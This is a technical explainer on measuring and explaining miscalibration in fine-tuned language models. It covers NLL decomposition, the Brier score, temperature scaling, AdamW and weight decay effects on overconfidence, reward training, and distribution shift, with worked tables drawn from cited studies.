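Negative log-likelihood can be split into a calibration part and a refinement part. For a group of questions that received the same forecast, the calibration part is the KL divergence between the observed frequencies of the answers and the forecast, and it is zero if they match. The refinement part is the uncertainty that would remain if the model replaced its forecast with those frequencies. It is low when the forecasts sort questions into groups whose answers are nearly certain. Averaging each part over all questions gives the split for the whole test.

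Meteorologists knew of this split for a related score in the 1960s. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a general version for proper scores, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves another for sequences of forecasts grouped into bins.

To apply it to the ten questions, treat them as a miniature of a large test in which, whenever the model is wrong, each of the other three options is equally likely to be correct:

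| Confidence | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.0% | 1.67 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 66.7% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 50.0% | 1.25 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| All ten | 60.0% | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1.11 |

Almost all the calibration loss comes from the answers given with 95% confidence. The refinement part is close to 1.11, the loss the model would get if it gave every answer 60% confidence, so its confidence does very little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

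A uniform guess has a calibration part of zero and a refinement part of 1.39, which gives it the same NLL as the ten-question model even though it carries no information about the answers. The ten-question model's predictions do carry some information, so its refinement part is 0.28 lower, but its overconfidence adds a calibration part of 0.28. NLL alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so it needs to be reported with accuracy or a calibration measure.

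Some of the refinement loss may be unavoidable. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten items and three classes, in which an NLL of 1.12 splits into 0.29 for calibration and 0.83 for refinement. Even the best possible model would have an NLL of 0.64 there, because items with identical features belong to different classes. This unavoidable loss should be small for exam questions with one settled answer, but ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can add to it. Cong and colleagues report NLL beside ECE partly because ECE may be unreliable when annotators disagree.

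On real tests, two questions rarely get exactly the same probabilities, so computing the parts directly would require bins, with the problems described in the previous section. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative. It proves that the refinement part equals the lowest loss that any rule could achieve by replacing each set of probabilities with another, without looking at the question again. The calibration part is the amount by which this best rule would reduce the loss. The reduction from any such rule is therefore a lower bound on the calibration part. For example, if changing all confidences to 60% cuts the NLL by 0.28, the calibration part is at least 0.28.

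### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the other common proper scoring rule. It squares the difference between each option's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and adds the squares:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_{n,i}-y_{n,i})^2$$

The multiclass Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and a uniform guess over four options scores 0.75. Like NLL, it is strictly proper and splits into a calibration part and a refinement part.

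The Brier score and NLL differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extreme errors. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other options, has a Brier score of 1.87 and a loss of 4.09. If the confidence rises to 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 2.00, but the loss nearly doubles to 8.01. If a model gave the correct option a probability of zero even once, its NLL on the whole test would be infinite.

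The Brier score and NLL can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same forecasts. The ten-question model has a Brier score of 0.67, better than the 0.75 for a uniform guess, but its NLL is about the same as for a uniform guess. Using 60% confidence on every question would improve both scores, lowering the Brier score to 0.59.

The choice between NLL and the Brier score depends on how much extreme errors matter. NLL is useful when someone might act on an answer because the model gives it a probability of 99.9% instead of 95%, since NLL reflects that difference. The Brier score is safer if a few questions are likely to be mislabelled, because a model that correctly gives a wrong label a very low probability can have a very large NLL on that question.

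In practice, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score often rank models similarly. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found a high correlation between them for a wide range of image classifiers. Like Ferrer and Ramos, they divide the Brier score by the number of options, so a uniform guess over four options scores 0.1875 instead of 0.75. Other definitions halve the original score.

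### A case where ECE and NLL disagree

In Cong and colleagues' results on ARC-Easy, the two measures lead to opposite conclusions. The models were fine-tuned on ARC-Easy itself, so there is no distribution shift. The two Laplace methods start from the weights AdamW found, estimate how uncertain those weights are, and average predictions over that uncertainty. The diagonal version treats the errors in different weights as independent, while the KFAC version keeps some of the relations between them. BLoB learns the uncertainty during training. The last column shows the accuracy-based benchmark described above.

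| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL at constant confidence equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 88.4% | 10.5 points | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 80.5% | 34.5 points | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 87.9% | 15.1 points | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| BLoB | 88.6% | 4.1 points | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The diagonal Laplace method has a lower (better) NLL than AdamW, even though its ECE is more than three times as high and its accuracy is 8 percentage points lower.

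This is because the two models err in opposite directions. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate to the ECE. The diagonal Laplace model has an error rate of 19.5% and an ECE of 34.5 points, so at least 15 points must come from underconfidence. If the model is underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is 46%, although 80.5% of its answers are right.

AdamW's ECE of 10.5 points is close to its error rate of 11.6%. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is 98.9%, and its right answers contribute at most 0.02 to the NLL. The remaining 1.01 must then come from the errors. Since these are 11.6% of the answers, the average loss per error is almost 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.015% for the correct answer. A few even more extreme errors may account for much of this average.

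The diagonal Laplace model is less confident, so it has a moderate loss on most questions but avoids the enormous losses that these confident errors cause on a few. A model with 80.5% accuracy that gave every answer 46% confidence would lose 0.78 on each right answer and 1.71 on each wrong one, for an NLL of 0.96. The reported 0.85 is a little lower, probably because the diagonal Laplace model's confidence varies and is somewhat higher on its right answers.

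The KFAC version also has a higher ECE than AdamW but less than half the NLL, without the large drop in accuracy. Its accuracy is within half a point of AdamW's. On OpenBookQA, AdamW and the diagonal version look interchangeable on accuracy (81.6% and 81.4%) and ECE (16.3 and 17.1 points), but their NLLs are 1.32 and 0.61.

Ferrer and Ramos would settle such disagreements by the proper score and use calibration error only to find faults that can be fixed. That is reasonable if the probabilities must be used as they are. But on ARC-Easy it would favour the diagonal Laplace model over AdamW, even though giving every AdamW answer a confidence of 88.4% would bring AdamW's NLL down to 0.49, well below the Laplace model's 0.85. More than half of AdamW's NLL comes from miscalibration that this crude correction would remove, while the Laplace model's 8-point loss of accuracy is harder to repair.

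### Comparing NLL values

Small differences in definition can change NLL a great deal, and papers do not always state them.

Under some definitions, NLL is the sum of the losses rather than their mean. The ten questions would then have an NLL of 13.90, and a uniform guess on 500 four-option questions would have 693. A value near 1 on a test of that size is almost certainly a mean. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm. A uniform guess over four options has a mean NLL of 1.386 with the natural logarithm and 2 with base 2. Some papers report log-likelihood without the "negative", which reverses the sign, so higher values are better.

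For language models, the result also depends on which tokens are counted. A model's usual training loss averages over every token in a text, most of which may be easy to predict. Suppose a text has 50 tokens with a loss of 0.02 each, followed by an answer letter with a loss of 2.29. The average over all 51 tokens is 0.06, which almost completely hides the poor answer. The values in this section cover only the answer.

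For multiple-choice questions, the softmax can run over just the option letters or over the whole vocabulary. If the letters together hold 90% of the probability, using the whole vocabulary adds −ln 0.9, or 0.11, to the loss on that question. The benchmark of ln K, which is the loss from a uniform guess among K options, applies only when the softmax is restricted to the letters.

Tests with different numbers of options need different benchmarks. AdamW's NLL is 0.59 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 1.32 on OpenBookQA. Dividing each by its own benchmark gives 0.85 and 0.95, so the two results are much closer than they look. Ferrer and Ramos recommend a similar normalization, but divide by the NLL of the best forecast that ignores the questions. If 70% of the answers are "yes", that forecast always gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and its NLL is 0.61 instead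 of 0.69. A ratio above 1 means the model needs recalibration or replacement.

The benchmark for a mean NLL across several such tests is the mean of their separate benchmarks. Cong and colleagues report a mean NLL of 1.74 for AdamW over six datasets, three with two options and three with four, so the benchmark is 1.04.

Dividing NLL by ln K does not correct for difficulty. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases. The model that Cong and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with AdamW has an NLL of 1.32 there and 2.29 on college physics, an increase of 0.97. The benchmark based on accuracy also rises, from 0.68 to 1.35, so about two thirds of the increase would occur even if the model's confidence on every question equaled its accuracy on that test.

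Unlike ECE, NLL has no upward bias in small samples, but a few errors can dominate it. On a test of 100 questions, one extra error at 99.9% confidence raises it by about 0.08. If the losses varied as much as in the ten-question example, the standard error on 100 questions would be about 0.16. Differences of a few hundredths between methods on a single MMLU subject therefore mean little unless the methods' losses are compared question by question.

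### NLL after temperature scaling

Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare NLL only after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. This changes a model's confidence but not its answers. The temperature learned in training can be far from the best one, and they show that comparing models at poor temperatures can produce an almost arbitrary ranking. They call the score computed after scaling the calibrated log-likelihood.

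For the ten questions, the best temperature is about 2.2. It lowers the three confidence levels from 95%, 75% and 55% to about 68%, 48% and 38%, and the NLL from 1.39 to 1.14. (This example fits and scores the temperature on the same questions, which a real evaluation must not do.) The NLL is still slightly above the refinement part of 1.11 because using one temperature for all answers keeps the first group the most confident, although its answers are no more accurate than average.

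Temperature scaling is one of the possible rules for replacing probabilities, so by Berta and colleagues' theorem, the loss that remains after scaling estimates the refinement part, and the estimate is usually somewhat too high. Berta and colleagues prove that it is exact for a simplified two-class model with normally distributed inputs.

They also used it to decide when to stop training image classifiers. Choosing the stage with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test loss than choosing the stage with the lowest ordinary validation loss and then scaling. The ordinary loss combines the two parts, which reached their minimums at different times.

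In real evaluations, temperature scaling can reverse a ranking. Ashukha and colleagues tested ensembles of image classifiers on ImageNet, with and without averaging predictions over altered copies of each image. The averaging appeared to worsen the log-likelihood before temperature scaling, but improved it afterwards. They also compared ordinary networks with several Bayesian ones, which average over uncertain weights. After temperature scaling, much of the Bayesian networks' advantage disappeared, and ordinary networks matched them in most cases. A Bayesian method's lower raw NLL may therefore come more from a better temperature than from a better ability to identify the right answers.

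To get the temperature without a separate validation set, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set randomly into halves, fit the temperature on one half and compute the score on the other. They then swap the halves and do the same, and average the results over five random splits.

Negative log-likelihood is closely tied to accuracy, which limits its usefulness for fine-tuned language models. In the image experiments, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it, so the score may add little information beyond accuracy.

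Second, Ashukha and colleagues designed and tested the scaled NLL for data from the same source as the training data. Fitting the temperature on half of a shifted test set requires the correct answers to those questions, which a user facing unfamiliar questions does not have. The scaled NLL then measures how much useful information the model's probabilities contain, while the raw NLL measures how good the probabilities are as the user receives them. An overconfident model can have a good scaled NLL and a bad raw NLL.

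## Why fine-tuning with AdamW makes a model too confident

A model gets the lowest expected negative log-likelihood on new questions by giving accurate probabilities, but fine-tuning minimizes this loss on the training questions. After several passes over a small dataset, the model may get nearly all of those questions right. It can then lower the training loss only by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to test questions, where the model still makes mistakes. AdamW probably speeds this up, and its weight decay is normally too weak to prevent it, but other optimizers also produce overconfident models.

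### The loss after the answers are right

Take a question with four options, and suppose the correct option's logit exceeds each of the others by a margin m. The loss is

$$L(m)=\ln\left(1+3e^{-m}\right)$$

When the model prefers the correct option by a margin m, its loss L(m) falls as m increases and reaches zero only when m is infinite. If the model prefers a wrong option by the same margin, and the other three logits are equal, its loss is m + L(m).

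| Margin | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.1% | 0.341 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 0.053 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 0.0074 | 6.01 |
| 8 | 99.90% | 0.0010 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 10.00 |

Raising the margin from 6 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.007 on each right answer and raises it by 4 on each wrong one. The average loss therefore falls only if fewer than about one answer in 550 is wrong. On training questions that the model always gets right, raising the margin always lowers the loss.

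If a model with accuracy a used the same margin on every question, the best margin would be ln(3a/(1 − a)), which makes its confidence equal to a. This margin is 2.5 at 80% accuracy and 5.7 at 99%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. If a model gets every training question right but only 80% of the test questions, training therefore keeps pushing the margin up, although 2.5 would be best for the test.

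Confidence carries over from training questions to test questions because the same weights produce the logits for both. In a linear model, doubling the weights doubles every logit. In a LoRA model, the pretrained weights stay fixed and only the adapter's contribution grows. Such a model could in principle memorize its training questions without changing its other answers, so experiments are needed to determine whether it becomes overconfident on new questions.

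### Evidence from image classifiers

Guo and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2017. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate after 250 passes over the data. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. During the rest of training, test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, but test NLL rose again because the network's probabilities were getting worse. Deeper and wider networks can fit the training set more closely, and they also had higher ECEs, which is consistent with the explanation. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

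In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) examined which test images caused the rise in test loss. They trained a 50-layer network for 350 passes over CIFAR-10. The average test loss rose after pass 150, entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network's predictions on the misclassified images also became more confident throughout training. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to growing weights, since cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the weights are infinitely large.

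They then changed the loss but kept the same network and data. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct answer and γ is a constant. With γ = 3 and p = 0.95, the gradient is only about 1/2,000 of the cross-entropy gradient, so answers that are already confident barely change the weights. Test loss rose much less in the networks trained this way. Their final-layer weights started out larger than those of the cross-entropy network and ended up smaller. This supports the explanation more strongly than the training curves do, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and the effect shrank. However, focal loss only slows the growth, because its minimum is also at 100% confidence.

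Accuracy and calibration peak at different times during training, so stopping earlier to improve calibration can reduce accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the network trained with cross-entropy that had the lowest ECE on validation images, its test ECE improved but its test error rose significantly.

Their optimizer was stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which, unlike AdamW, does not rescale each weight's step. This kind of overconfidence can therefore occur without AdamW.

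### How fast confidence grows under gradient descent

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyse the growth for a linear classifier with two classes. They assume the training data are separable, meaning some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, and prove that no finite weights then minimize the loss. Gradient descent makes the weights grow forever, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the training loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

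A single margin m with the loss e^(−m) shows why growth is so slow. The gradient also has size e^(−m), so the margin grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=e^{-m}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m=\ln(1+t)$$

for a margin that starts at zero. Each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to the margin, because the steps shrink along with the loss.

If the final classifier gets a test example wrong, the loss on that example also grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The validation loss can therefore rise while the training loss approaches zero. Soudry and colleagues argue that continuing to train may still be worthwhile, because the boundary between the classes can keep improving. Their theorem describes where the boundary ends up and doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are reliable.

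### What AdamW does differently

At each step t, AdamW computes the gradient g of the loss on the current batch and updates two running averages for every weight w:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}-\lambda\,\eta_t\,w_{t-1}$$

Here m is the average gradient (not the margin), v is the average squared gradient, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. Practical versions also add a tiny constant to the denominator for stability. Without the weight decay term, the method is called Adam.

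Dividing by √v makes the steps insensitive to the size of the gradients. If all gradients shrink by a factor of a thousand, so do m and √v, and their ratio stays the same. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, describe Adam as a smoothed version of a rule that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. When almost no training loss is left, gradient descent hardly changes the weights, but AdamW can still take nearly full-size steps as long as successive gradients agree in sign. If they disagree, they cancel in m but not in v, and the steps get smaller.

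Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove how much difference this makes for a linear classifier that uses the whole training set at every step. After an initial period, they show that

$$\text{training loss}\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{n}\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_{\tau}\eta_\tau\Bigr)$$

where n is the number of examples, the sum runs over the later steps, and γ is the largest margin that weights between −1 and 1 can achieve on all the examples. It follows that every training margin is at least γ/4 times the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, that sum grows as √t, much faster than the logarithm for gradient descent.

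Other methods that rescale the gradient also converge this fast. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that when the learning rate is inversely proportional to the gradient's size, gradient descent's distance from its final boundary shrinks roughly as 1/√t instead of 1/log t.

These results require separable data, which Zhang and colleagues note is easy to satisfy when a model has at least as many weights as training examples. A LoRA adapter with 6 million weights, trained on a few thousand questions, easily meets that condition, but the proofs do not cover language models, which are not linear. Real fine-tuning also stops after a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.00005, so the learning rates over their 10,000 steps add up to only 0.25, and no single weight can move far. The logits can still change a lot, because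 millions of small weight changes can all shift them in the same direction.

### The direction of the weights

Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the optimizer also affects which one training approaches. For a given margin on the training data, gradient descent approaches the weights with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam instead approaches weights whose largest entry is as small as possible, which favours solutions that rely on many weights.

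An invented example shows how this could affect confidence on unfamiliar data. A classifier has two weights and one training example, with features 1 and 0.1. Gradient descent and Adam both start with the weights at zero and train until the logit for the correct class is 5. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the features, about 4.95 and 0.50. Adam makes both weights about 4.55, because the two gradients have the same sign and Adam's steps don't depend on their sizes.

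| New example | Logit, gradient descent | Confidence | Logit, Adam | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), as in training | 5.00 | 99% | 5.00 | 99% |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 62% | 4.55 | 99% |
| (1, −1) | 4.46 | 99% | 0.00 | 50% |

Adam is far more confident on the second example, where the feature that was weak in training is strong, and far less confident on the third. The two methods fit the training data equally well and differ only on new data, so the direction could either reduce or increase overconfidence under distribution shift. The theory does not show which is more common in language models.

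The result about direction also depends on how many examples go into each step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step and constructs datasets on which it approaches the same solution as gradient descent, though in general its direction depends on the data. Fine-tuning with batches of four is much closer to this case than to using the whole training set at once. But changing the batch size does not give the loss a finite minimum, so training still pushes the model toward higher confidence.

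### Why weight decay does so little

Weight decay counteracts weight growth. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW uses the whole training set at each step and converges, every weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This limit would keep confidence from growing indefinitely, even on separable data.

At a typical setting of λ = 0.01, however, the limit is 100. The weights in a short fine-tuning run, which each move by a fraction of one, never come near it. The shrinkage along the way is also tiny. With a learning rate of 0.00005, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.0000005, and 5,000 steps give

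$$(1-0.01\times 0.00005)^{5000}\approx 0.9975$$

This is a reduction of 0.25%, or 0.19% with the falling learning rate that Yang and colleagues used. If the learning rate stayed at its full value, weight decay alone would take about 2 million steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its original size.

Yang and colleagues in fact set the decay to zero, which makes AdamW identical to Adam. Samplawski and colleagues tested the difference directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on WinoGrande training sets of four sizes, with and without a decay of 0.01:

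| Training examples | ECE without decay | ECE with decay of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 26.4 points | 25.9 points |
| 640 | 22.7 points | 22.2 points |
| 2,558 | 17.0 points | 17.3 points |
| 10,234 | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |

The differences are at most half a point and go in both directions.

Guo and colleagues found that weight decay had a much larger effect in image classifiers. Increasing it kept improving the calibration of their 110-layer network, even beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. The length of training and the learning rate probably explain the difference. Mukhoti and colleagues used a schedule whose learning rates add up to roughly 6,000 over all training steps, compared with 0.25 for Yang and colleagues. With a total of 6,000, a decay of only 0.0001 would shrink a weight by almost half if nothing else changed it.

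Stronger weight decay might help in fine-tuning too, but with LoRA it shrinks only the added matrices. This pulls the model back toward the pretrained one and undoes some of the fine-tuning. The resulting model might be no better calibrated than the pretrained one.

### Passes over the data

If repeated training on the same questions causes overconfidence, the models that see each question most often should be the most overconfident. Yang and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B allow a rough check. They fine-tuned the model separately on six datasets and compared the resulting models after 5,000 steps of four questions each, or 20,000 questions. That is 31 passes over the smallest dataset and two over the largest.

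The last column gives ECE as a share of the error rate, because the error rate limits how much overconfidence can add to the ECE. At 100%, the model would be completely certain of every answer.

| Dataset | Training questions | Passes | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | ECE as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 640 | 31 | 67.4% | 31.2 points | 3.15 | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 66.3% | 31.0 points | 3.28 | 92% |
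| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 9 | 84.7% | 13.4 points | 1.26 | 88% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,558 | 8 | 73.4% | 23.0 points | 1.51 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 4 | 78.7% | 16.1 points | 0.99 | 76% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 2 | 86.1% | 4.0 points | 0.35 | 29% |

The share falls as the number of passes falls. On small WinoGrande, the model was right about two thirds of the time, with a mean confidence of up to 98.6%. On BoolQ, it was right 86.1% of the time, with a mean confidence of at most 90.1%. The passes and shares are calculated from published figures, using dataset sizes from Samplawski and colleagues.

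The six datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and number of options, any of which could contribute to the pattern. WinoGrande itself offers a better test, because its training sets are nested: each larger set contains all the smaller ones. Samplawski and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 on four of these sets, always for 5,000 steps of four examples, and tested every model on the same 1,267 sentences. Their results without weight decay give the following shares of the error rate:

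| Model | 160 examples (125 passes) | 640 examples (31 passes) | 2,558 examples (8 passes) | 10,234 examples (2 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91% | 94% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94% | 95% | 76% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 93% | 86% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 95% | 91% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93% | 94% | 91% | 41% |

After 31 or more passes over the training set, every model is close to completely certain of its wrong answers, whereas none is after two passes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the NLL falls from 3.03 with the smallest training set to 0.36 with the largest, and only the largest brings it below the 0.69 of a uniform guess.

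In the column for eight passes, the share rises from 39% in the smallest model to 91% in the two largest. A model has to get its training answers right before raising confidence becomes the only way to lower the loss, and larger models probably reach that stage sooner, which may explain the rise. After this training, the smallest model gets only 57.6% of the test sentences right, so it may not have learned the training answers either. Samplawski and colleagues do not report the training accuracy needed to confirm this, and the smallest model's ECE varied widely between runs.

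Both comparisons hold the number of steps fixed, so a smaller dataset always means more passes over the data. They therefore cannot show whether the repetition or the small number of different examples does more harm. Yang and colleagues also tracked each model throughout training on an unchanged dataset, and found that the NLL of ordinary fine-tuning became very large. This suggests that repetition is at least part of the cause.

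It also suggests stopping earlier on small datasets. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the remaining 20%. The ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 16.1 points to 9.8, but on small WinoGrande it was still 30.8. Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy does not reliably prevent overconfidence, because accuracy can keep improving after the model has become too confident.

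Restricting the adapter does not seem to help much either. Samplawski and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA matrices and found only minor differences in the results.

Larger models can look better calibrated simply because they make fewer mistakes. On OpenBookQA, the ECE after fine-tuning falls from 20.9 points for Qwen3-0.6B to 4.6 points for Qwen3-14B. But the error rate falls faster, from 30.5% to 5.4%, so the ECE rises from 69% to 85% of the error rate, and the larger model's confidence is no more useful for spotting its mistakes.

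### Before and after fine-tuning

The starting model also matters. Samplawski and colleagues report scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning for models with 8 billion weights. Four of the six datasets below are new to research on Bayesian versions of LoRA: in Circuit Logic, the model gives the output of a logic circuit; in SLAKE, it answers yes-or-no questions about medical images; in SymbolicRegressionQA, it identifies the formula that produced a graph; and in MathVerse, it solves math problems with diagrams.

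| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy before and after | NLL before | NLL after | NLL of uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 640 | 51.1%, 76.0% | 1.656 | 2.614 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2%, 91.8% | 0.947 | 0.833 | 1.386 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2%, 51.3% | 1.749 | 4.757 | 1.386 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9%, 89.2% | 0.778 | 0.980 | 0.693 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 38.7%, 84.2% | 2.007 | 0.294 | 0.693 |
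| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3%, 96.6% | 1.918 | 0.092 | 1.386 |

On small WinoGrande, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points but made the NLL much worse, though the original model's NLL was already more than twice that of a uniform guess. Five of the six starting models had a worse NLL than a uniform guess, so their probabilities were poor before fine-tuning.

On the two datasets with 10,000 examples, fine-tuning greatly improved the probabilities. The model trained on SymbolicRegressionQA has an ECE of 1.6 points. Its NLL is 0.092, about half the 0.19 the model would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy, so its confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW can evidently produce good probabilities with enough examples and only about two passes over them.

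MathVerse is the opposite case. Accuracy barely changed, so the model learned little that applied to new problems, yet its NLL rose from 1.749 to 4.757. About 14 passes over 1,465 problems made it very confident, with an ECE of 43.9 points, close to its error rate of 48.7%.

The starting model already answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so it had few new answers to learn, and on most questions the loss could fall only through higher confidence. Under gradient descent, such questions would hardly change the weights, because their gradients are small. AdamW rescales small gradients, so they can have more effect. After fine-tuning, the model's ECE is 7.9 points, about 90% of its error rate. The NLL still improved slightly, because the starting model was also badly calibrated. Its NLL was 0.947, whereas a constant confidence of 91.2% would have given 0.39. Familiar training data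 did not protect this model from overconfidence, but one dataset is not enough to tell whether familiar data is worse than unfamiliar data.

### One pass over new data, and training on rewards

When a model sees each training question only once, every question is as new to it as a test question. Too much confidence then raises the average training loss, and training corrects it. Pretraining is closer to this situation than fine-tuning on a small dataset is. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but that models are poorly calibrated after large-scale instruction training.

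That later training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can cause overconfidence in a different way. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and trains the model to maximize the expected reward. If option i has a true chance q_i of being right and the model chooses it with probability p_i, the expected reward is the sum of p_i q_i over all options. This is the improper score from the previous section. It is highest when the model puts 100% on the option most likely to be right, so even an unlimited supply of new questions would not make the model's probabilities match the true chances.

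Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model's probabilities π_i. If the penalty is the KL divergence from the starting model, the best probabilities are

$$p_i \;\propto\; \pi_i\, e^{\,q_i/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is perfectly calibrated and gives one option 60% and the other three 13.3% each. With β = 0.1, the best probability for the first option is 99.4%. The penalty keeps it below 100% but not near 60%. Training on people's preferences often has the same form, with a reward learned from comparisons between answers. Confidence then depends on both how strongly people prefer an answer and how likely it is to be right.

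Supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce better-calibrated models than reinforcement learning or preference training when it uses plenty of new data, but still cause severe overconfidence after 31 passes over 640 sentences. A fair comparison between the methods would need similar amounts of data and numbers of passes, and the same measure of confidence, either option probabilities or stated certainty.

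### Separating AdamW from the loss

The language-model experiments described here used AdamW but did not isolate its contribution. A direct test would train two copies of the same pretrained model, starting from the same LoRA matrices, one with AdamW and the other with stochastic gradient descent. Comparing the copies after equal numbers of steps would show whether AdamW raises confidence faster, and a second comparison at equal training loss would show whether the direction of AdamW's weights makes a difference on new questions. Each optimizer would need its own tuned learning rate, since a poor one could leave its model less confident simply because the model had learned less.

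Studies that replace AdamW with a Bayesian method also change the training objective. Cong and colleagues use IVON, which learns a distribution over the weights, and BLoB adds a penalty to the loss when its distribution moves away from a fixed prior. If either method reduces overconfidence, the new objective may be the reason, and AdamW's update rule may have contributed little to the problem.

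## Why calibration can fail when the questions change

Training that keeps raising the logits makes a model overconfident even on questions like those it trained on. Changing the questions adds a separate problem, because a model with the same weights can be perfectly calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a question with its options and y for the right answer. Researchers sort distribution shifts by what stays the same when the data change.

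In covariate shift, the questions change but the rule for the right answer, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a model fine-tuned on elementary science might be tested on college physics. Any question that appeared in both sets would have the same answer in each.

In label shift, some answers become more common, while the distribution of questions for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a model reads doctors' notes and answers whether the patient has flu. Half the patients have flu in winter and one in ten in summer. In both seasons, 90% of the notes on flu patients mention a fever, compared with 30% of the notes on other patients. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient whose note mentions a fever has flu is 75% in winter but only 25% in summer.

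In concept shift, the right answer to the same question changes, and the change can follow any pattern. For example, the answer to "How many planets orbit the Sun?" was nine until astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, and has been eight since.

The move from OpenBookQA to college physics is closest to covariate shift, but it fits the definition poorly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that every new input could also have occurred in the old data. OpenBookQA is an elementary science set with almost no college physics, so theorems about covariate shift are of little help here.

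### A calibrated model that fails on a new mix

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer on two types of question. Type A asks for a fact, and the model is right 95% of the time. Type B needs a calculation, and it is right 55% of the time. Its calibration depends entirely on the mix:

| Mix of A to B | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 90% | 95% | 5 points (underconfident) |
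| 7 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 1 to 1 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Only B | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

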